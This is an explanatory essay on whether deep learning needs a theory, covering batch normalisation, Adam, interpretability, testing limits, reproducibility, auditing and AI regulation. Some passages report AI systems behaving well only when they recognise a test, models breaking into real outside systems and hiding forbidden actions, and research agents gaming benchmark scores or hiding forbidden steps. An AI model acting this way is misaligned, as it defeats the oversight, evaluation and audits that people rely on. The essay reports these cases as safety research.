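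LeCun also said that insisting on theory had already set back neural network research. The loss of a neural network is not convex and can have many separate minima, so nobody could prove that training would converge. Researchers turned to convex methods, which had such proofs, and neglected neural networks for over ten years despite good evidence that the networks worked. LeCun compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Theory was misleading in this case because the lack of a convergence proof was not evidence that training would fail.

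In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that trial and error was important and praised people who are good at it. He said the problem was teaching, and that "math for math's sake won't help". Newcomers, he said, saw entire models that worked as if by magic. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let them reason about small parts.

According to Synced, LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist. He compared the problem to the motion of three bodies under gravity and the flow of fluids, neither of which can be solved with a general formula. Engineers still predict both by solving the known equations numerically, so the lack of a formula does not rule out a useful theory.

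*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a reply on the blog Windows on Theory, conceded that practical work should not wait for theory. It defended starting with the simplest cases when the aim is understanding, because researchers can extend what they learn from them to harder cases.

### Batch normalisation and Adam

Rahimi and LeCun differed mainly over how much harm a missing or mistaken explanation does, since neither wanted to ban unexplained methods. Rahimi's example in his talk was batch normalisation. He asked for evidence that it reduces internal covariate shift, the reason its inventors had given for its success. Within six months, Santurkar and colleagues showed that this reason was wrong, using the noise experiment described in the introduction. By then engineers had used the method successfully for three years, as LeCun would have expected.

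The mistake mattered more to anyone who wanted to replace batch normalisation, which works poorly with small batches. The covariate-shift account suggests finding another way to stabilise the internal distributions. A later analysis suggested looking instead at how the signal's variance grows in residual networks, where each block adds its output to its input. If a block's input and output are independent and have the same variance, each block doubles the variance of the signal, which grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ after 50 blocks. If batch normalisation resets each block's output to a variance of 1, the total grows by only 1 per block and reaches 51. The last block then contributes about 2% of the variance, so the network starts out close to one that passes its input through unchanged.

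In a 2020 analysis, Soham De and Samuel Smith found that very deep residual networks could train without batch normalisation if each block's output was multiplied by a trainable factor that started at zero. In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues built on this work to train image classifiers that matched the best normalised ones. These replacements came closer to being led by theory than batch normalisation itself, which was explained only after it was introduced.

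The history of the Adam optimiser is more favourable to LeCun's view. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam fails.

In one version of the problem, a single weight receives the gradients 3, −1 and −1 in a repeating cycle. They add up to 1, so the weight should fall, and plain gradient descent with learning rate η lowers it by η per cycle. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. If the average keeps only 10% of its old value at each step, the three divisors settle at about 2.86, 1.31 and 1.04, and the three steps are −1.05η, +0.76η and +0.97η. Because Adam shrinks the one large gradient much more than the two small ones, the weight rises by 0.68η per cycle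 until it reaches the worst point in its allowed range.

Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the largest running average so far. This makes all three divisors 2.86, so the weight falls by 0.35η per cycle, as it should. They proved that AMSGrad converges on convex problems and reported better results than Adam in small experiments.

AMSGrad did not replace Adam. In 2021 Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig compared 15 popular optimisers on eight tasks and found that no newer method consistently beat Adam. Adam's default settings help explain this. They keep 99.9% of the old average at each step, so in the example the divisor stays near 1.91 and the weight falls by 0.52η per cycle. Reddi and colleagues had fixed the memory first and then chosen a problem. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that if the problem is fixed first, as it is when an engineer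 chooses settings, a long enough memory lets Adam get close to a solution under certain conditions.

The counterexample is correct, but it was misleading as advice about which optimiser to use, and engineers lost little by ignoring it. They still lack an explanation of why Adam and similar methods consistently beat plain gradient descent on language models, which Simon and colleagues list as an open question. Engineers also could not tell from good benchmark results that Adam's rescaling makes the output logits drift, which contributed to the late divergences described earlier.

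### The case for a theory of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026, revised November), Simon and colleagues, like LeCun, cite the steam engine and the aeroplane as technologies that came before theory. They add that aerodynamics later led to better aircraft, and that thermodynamics explained much more than engines.

Some researchers argue that neural networks are unusually well suited to theory. A researcher can record every weight, gradient and internal value, and the equation that updates the weights is known exactly. The difficulty is that this equation leads to complex behavior when millions of weights interact with real data.

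Their evidence that a theory is emerging comes from five areas of research, four of which are described here. Some simplified networks, such as those without nonlinear functions, can be solved exactly. Infinitely wide or deep networks are easier to analyse than real ones and still share some of their behaviour. Simple laws describe overall quantities such as loss, which follows scaling laws. Theorists can also separate the effects of some hyperparameters, which is how µP allows a learning rate tuned at one network width to be used at another.

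The fifth area is behaviour shared by different networks. Simon and colleagues cite a finding about diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in steps. Models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same noise. If the architecture hardly affects the result, a theory may be able to leave out most architectural details. The evidence that networks develop similar internal representations is weaker, because recent work cited by Simon and colleagues found that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

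Proponents of a mathematical theory want it to reduce how much developers have to tune settings, help them design datasets, and give AI safety research a firmer basis. They also argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI, and that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly. A theory could identify which quantities regulations should refer to.

A theory of training would help safety partly through mechanistic interpretability. Researchers there often assume that features correspond to directions in the space of a network's internal values, or that a particular behaviour depends on a small set of components. The theory could show when such assumptions hold. Research on model editing shows why this matters, since locating a fact in a network turned out to be little help in choosing which layer to edit.

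Sceptics object that decades of work have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes that need explaining are recent, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Another objection is that language models are too complicated. They answer that a theory of one part, such as µP, can be useful without a theory of the whole. They expect theory to remain far from questions about a model's personality or goals, much as physics is far from psychology.

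### What the critics dispute

In *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, LawrenceC (2026) found the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case for its usefulness. He wrote that learning mechanics had mostly explained results that were already known. He accepted µP as an exception but noted engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a very simple model. The K2 team's measured learning rates, described earlier, support the first of these claims.

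LawrenceC also argued that the programme would not help anyone audit a particular network, because it does not try to identify the algorithms that network has learned. This limit follows from Simon and colleagues' preference for average-case predictions. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that networks trained in a certain way reach 95% accuracy on average. One such network might make errors at random, while another might get every image of a rare disease wrong. An auditor needs to know which of these networks they have, and the prediction does not distinguish them. The objection is therefore sound where the theory offers only average-case results, though these could still help an auditor decide what to measure.

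One commenter on the review thought theorists should have been studying data instead of training. The mathematics of training is already sophisticated, the commenter argued, so its failure to connect with leading language models suggests that most of the complexity lies in the data. Similarly, a good theory of single neurons would help show how much of the brain's complexity comes from how neurons are organised. The commenter admitted that existing ideas about the structure of data are too vague to refute easily. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet engine, but nobody knows how to calculate this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

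In reply, LawrenceC pointed to a 2016 result that had already shown the need to consider data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly labeled images, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. Such a network can only guess on new images, but the same architecture does well on them when it trains on the true labels. A theory based only on what the architecture can represent therefore can't explain the difference. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* calls this the result that did the most to shatter the optimism of the time.

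But the way networks learn must matter as well as the data because, as LawrenceC put it, a rock cannot learn from any dataset. Simon and colleagues also say that both theories are needed. The Waterbirds example supports them, since the shortcut came from both the correlation in the images and the larger gradient on the background.

Within days LawrenceC partly changed his mind. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains that he had regarded µP as the isolated achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang. He then read earlier research from Google on how signals pass through random networks and saw that Yang's work had grown out of it. Several groups had built on one another's results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. He still thought theorists were far from explaining why large networks do well on new data or which features they learn. He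 also agreed with a commenter that µP had little to do with safety.

### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Interpretability researchers do study particular networks, but two leading teams have given up full explanation as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems. Their own and others' progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed them.

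Their main example was the sparse autoencoder, described in the last section. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately its features reconstructed the original embedding. But the reconstruction was never perfect, and nobody knew what a smaller error implied about how well they understood the model. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

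The team now ties each project to a measurable task and tries the simplest method first, but Nanda and colleagues warn that a task can be a poor substitute for the real goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. Nanda and colleagues do not claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it.

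A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The interpretability team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. One tool Anthropic has developed trains its model Claude to translate its own internal numerical values into readable text.

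The change concerns priorities and does not show that full explanation is impossible. The company Goodfire has since argued that the individual units of a transformer are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of unit activations in a mixture-of-experts model and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns the model has never seen. Testingthewaters also proposes that any explanation of a model should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

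### Repairs found by automated search

The strongest recent evidence for empirical methods comes from AI agents that search for repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten faults, including deceiving users, flattering them and complying with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each method could train for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and each search could last up to 48 hours.

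The agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 has gained 0.3 of a possible 0.6, or half. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

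For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results fit the definition of a repair quite well, although the three capability tests could have missed other damage.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea for each fault. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents had about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the top method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 0.02, the top score would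 be about 0.05 too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The study shows that a search can repair a fault without a derivation if someone can measure the fault well. Good measurement was essential because methods that agents had optimised for a single benchmark did not generalise. Some agents also tried to exploit the scoring by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, imitating the benchmark in their training data, or hiding a forbidden step. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which a monitoring system found cheating.

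The search also drew partly on theory, since the agents began by reading published research. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. This prevented the agent from inventing a reason afterwards, but a method could still succeed for a reason other than the one in its paper, as batch normalisation did.

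### What testing cannot show

A model that passes every test may still fail often enough to matter. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent trials show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.0003, this chance is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing all 10,000 trials therefore rules out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. With n trials, the limit is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The table applies this limit to a model that answers a billion requests a day.

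| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and the developer must restart the count after changing the weights, unless there is good reason to think the change is harmless.

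The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, made by rewording each of 100 scenarios 100 times. If the model fails on either every version of a scenario or none, the test amounts to only 100 trials, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%.

A larger problem is that the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the test leaves out a kind of input that makes up 1% of real requests, the model could fail on all of them, and its overall failure rate could be just above 1% however many trials the developer runs. Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs that testers missed.

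Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. Nanda and colleagues report that Anthropic measured a misalignment rate of 0% when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. At that rate, the probability of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials is about 1 in 4,000, so chance would be a poor explanation for the original result. The subtraction might have had side effects, which Nanda and colleagues consider a central difficulty with this method.

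This example supports both sides. The researchers needed some understanding of the model's internal state, because more trials of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. But that understanding was very incomplete. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing.

Medicine is the best precedent for relying on tests alone. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Drug trials are informative because the participants resemble later patients, and being observed does not change how their bodies respond to the drug. The precedent applies well to a neural network if its test inputs resemble those it will receive in use and it behaves the same way in both settings. Relying on the tests in other conditions requires a reason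 to think the results will carry over, and repeating the same tests does not provide one.

### Will AI supply the theory?

AI's mathematical results in 2026 suggest another answer to the dispute, which is to let AI develop the theory. In October, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which several results about neural networks depended on, as described in the last section.

Simon and colleagues give three reasons to keep working on theory. First, they argue that theory is already useful. Second, they think AI is unlikely to solve the subject suddenly on its own, so human experts will remain involved. Third, they argue that people will need a theory they can understand if they want to oversee AI systems. LawrenceC considers this three-part argument the weakest of their replies to sceptics, largely because he doubts that current theoretical work is useful.

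The prediction that human experts will remain involved now seems less certain, because an Anthropic model found the core of the company's 3-SAT algorithm without human input. AI agents may be well suited to working on theories of deep learning, since a computer can check the proofs and experiments on small networks are quick and need little compute. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study already proposed methods, trained models and compared results.

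But a theory of training, unlike a famous conjecture, usually does not come with an exact statement. For batch normalisation, the difficult step was finding which property of the method mattered. Santurkar and colleagues did this with an experiment before they proved anything about the smoother loss. A machine-checked theorem about internal covariate shift could have been correct and still described the wrong cause. The AMSGrad theorem was correct but led to poor advice because its assumptions did not match practice. Checking a proof does not show whether its assumptions hold for a real network, so AI would also have to design good experiments and report them honestly.

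How much people need to understand depends on what they want to check. They can trust the result of a long proof without reading every line if the statement is short and a computer has verified the rest. They could trust an AI-written proof about a network in the same way if they understood its statement and assumptions. This is possible for a statement like "no change of up to 1/255 per colour value alters this label". Nobody has yet written an equally exact statement for "this model does not deceive its users", and if an AI wrote one, people would still have to judge whether it meant what they wanted.

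## What would predictable and auditable models require?

A claim such as "this model does not deceive its users" is useful only if someone can check it. A model is predictable to the degree that we can forecast its behaviour on new inputs with a stated error. It is auditable if an outsider can confirm or refute a claim about it with the access they have.

A predictable model may still be a bad one, since a classifier that mislabels every image is easy to forecast. The difficulty of forecasting depends on what we want to forecast. The two networks from the last section are both 95% accurate, but one makes errors at random and the other gets every image of a rare disease wrong. A forecast of 950 right answers in the next thousand will be about right for both. For a single image, the best forecast for the first network is always a 0.95 probability of a right answer, which has an average squared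 error of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. For the second, someone who knows its weakness and the patient's true diagnosis can forecast without error whether each answer will be right.

Whether a model can be audited depends on the claim being checked as well as the model. Anyone who can send questions to a model can check its score on a public test, but checking that its training data contained no medical records requires access to the data. Even full access may not be enough to confirm that a model has no backdoor, because of the cryptographic results mentioned earlier.

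Forecasters and auditors need a claim precise enough to test, access to the evidence, a way to reproduce outputs, measures with a known error, and a way to tell when the model is being used outside the conditions in which it was tested.

### Claims precise enough to test

Companies' claims about safety are much less exact than the specifications used in formal verification. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment in its models was "very unlikely". It supported this with four narrower claims, two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". These draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the models' actual training, and alignment tests.

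To test such a claim, we need to know what probability the words stand for and how the pieces of evidence combine. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at 1 to 4, and each of three tests is three times as likely to give a good result if the model is aligned. If the tests are independent, three good results lower the odds to 1 to 108, a probability of about 0.9%. If a misaligned model that passes one test would pass them all, the three results count as one, and the probability is still about 8%. Anthropic says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, a weakness that several tests could share. Outsiders can repeat a test, but checking that two tests fail independently is much harder.

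### Access to the model and its records

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. They recommended access to weights, gradients and internal values, and to information about training, data and the developer's own tests. For example, the attack on an image classifier described earlier needs the direction in which to change each of 150,528 numbers. An auditor with the weights can get every direction from one gradient calculation, while one who has to change a single number at a time and watch the output needs 150,529 runs.

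Outside evaluators of leading models often work with less. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, made a preliminary assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

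Records of past behaviour can matter as much as the model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It later found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed, a gap it noticed only while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so an auditor who could only question the current models would have had little chance of finding it.

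Auditors may also need access to more than the model. Neumann and Singh describe a workplace support chatbot in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines, and another company's software classifies the case as a crisis. The language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. An audit of the language model would find nothing wrong, and publishing its weights would not help because the database and the classifier would remain hidden.

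### Getting the same output twice

An auditor who reports a bad answer will want to reproduce it. Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, but most can also run at "temperature 0", where they always choose the most likely token. The output should then be the same every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

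Such differences are possible because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit. This counts against a common explanation for the differences, that the processor's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order.

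The order of addition changed for another reason. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs became identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

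Theory guided this repair, although the mathematics is elementary. The analysis identified the cause, predicted that a fixed order would make the outputs identical, and led directly to the new routines. The repair also helped with training. In one reinforcement learning run, small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them caused the reward to collapse. Making the two agree exactly prevented the collapse, as did a standard statistical correction.

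Reproducing an output on another machine is harder. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors can also change a model's answers, especially in models that write out long reasoning, where an early difference can grow. An auditor therefore needs a record of the hardware and software as well as the prompt.

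### One right answer and sixteen

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still fail when someone rewords the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that require the same skill.

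Each model answered every question six times with its usual random sampling. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the chance that four attempts would all be right. If a model gets five of six right, its single-try accuracy is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and only five of them avoid the wrong one, so the chance of four right answers is 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. The table shows average percentages for five of the models.

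| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, although each was almost certain to get at least one of the 16 attempts right. A developer who needs every step of an automated process to succeed would learn little from the one-try score.

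GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. If its errors were independent, its one-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it about a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of answering correctly on all 16 attempts, but the actual figure is much higher. Concentrated errors are easy to forecast once someone has found them. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

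Finding the questions a model will fail is difficult, because failing one question in a family was only weak evidence that it would fail the others. If results on the four questions in each family had been independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would have answered all four correctly in about 77.4% of families, close to its actual 80.5%. Human intuition is also a poor guide, since the rank correlation between human and model accuracy across 19 types of task was −0.64. The models almost always got logical deduction right, where people did worst, but did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

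These scores should not be read as estimates of reliability in ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and people answering the original questions were right only 90.8% of the time on a single try. The strictest score also has a margin of error of 4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.2 for GPT-6.2 Sol, which came second with 86.9%. These margins account for chance in the selection of questions, but not for differences between the test and real requests.

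### Leaving the tested conditions

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test, so a model needs some way to detect unfamiliar conditions. An obvious mathematical approach is to train a second model to estimate how probable each input is, then flag the improbable ones, but this can fail badly. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they had trained on.

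High-dimensional statistics can explain how this happens. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of these numbers add up to about 3,072, and the total rarely differs from that by more than about 200. An image in which every number is 0 has a probability density e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image, yet nobody would ever see one. A plain, low-contrast picture can therefore have a very high density and still be nothing like the training data. The simple rule failed because a high density does not mean that an input is typical.

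Better detectors exist, but none can work in every setting. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that in some settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no algorithm can learn to separate them.

The testers may also be wrong about the conditions. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A detector that examined only the prompts would have found nothing unusual, so developers also have to monitor what a model is connected to. Of the needs listed above, current methods probably meet this one least well.

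### Models built to be easier to analyse

Developers could also design networks whose computations people can follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small OpenAI language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. After every training step, the software kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would have about 1,000 connections instead of a million.

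To measure whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

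A second circuit shows how an explanation can make a model more predictable. The model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a list nested inside another with two. The circuit computes the average number of opening brackets per token and compares it with a threshold, rather than counting them. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, so we would expect the model to close it with only one bracket. We would also expect extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list to make the model close the list with two.

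Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full model, and it made both mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. A benchmark with only short lists would not have revealed this fault, but the explanation showed where to look for it.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making the model wider improves both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones.

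They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its internal values into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark unit and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of mark. A similar change for a second task had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in sparse models also have a clear meaning, unlike those in ordinary models.

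### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a system to have a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. A safety specification states which property must hold. A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or something weaker, such as a limit on the probability of failure.

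For example, the specification for a self-driving car might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle. In the world model, the car travels at 20 metres per second, sees obstacles 100 metres ahead, starts braking half a second after reacting to one and slows by at least 6 metres per second every second. It covers 10 metres before braking and at most 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres, while braking. A verifier can therefore prove that a car that reacts to every obstacle 45 metres away will always stop in time.

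On ice, the car may slow by only 1 metre per second every second and need 210 metres to stop. The proof is still correct, but the world model no longer describes the road. The proposal recommends cautious world models that also allow for unlikely conditions. But a model that always allows for ice can guarantee safety only below about 49 kilometres per hour, even on a dry road. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that for most threats in the physical world, nobody has a model or data good enough to support a strong guarantee.

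A world model learned from data has errors of its own. Suppose its predicted probabilities for the next moment are never off by more than 0.001 in total. Over 100 steps these errors can add up to 0.1, so a proof that the probability of failure is 0.01% in the model guarantees only that it is at most about 10% in reality. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make such a model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic and cites methods that learn a simplified world model and measure its error, which would at least let a verifier include that error in the guarantee.

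Specifications can be wrong too. A car that never moves satisfies a specification that only forbids collisions, so the specification must also require useful driving. Specifying that a chatbot must not manipulate its users is much harder, since people disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the intended use require, which makes the approach more plausible for a car's brakes than for a general assistant.

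Exact verification methods can handle only small networks. A developer could avoid this limit by having a large model write a short control program and a proof that a computer can check. The guarantee would apply to the program, so the large model could remain unexplained. This would not help with a chatbot, because the output that matters is the text the model itself generates.

### What auditors find and what the law requires

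Existing audits of leading models mostly examine arguments and evidence supplied by the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

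Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The audit result is useful, but it is a judgement about an argument, and the agreement on low risk may not apply to more capable models.

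METR got more access for a review published in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had been more critical of the company's February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim that this risk was very low.

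These reviews were voluntary, but some American states are introducing legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law will take effect in January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) on the news site The Paypers. It will also require a published framework, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

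None of these laws requires a mathematical account of how a model works, and no developer could supply one for a large language model. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, but the company may have chosen tests that would miss a dangerous fault. Regulators could ask for more without waiting for a full theory. For example, they could require any company that reports a failure rate to include the margin of error, the number of independent trials, and enough detail about the software and hardware for an outsider to repeat the test.
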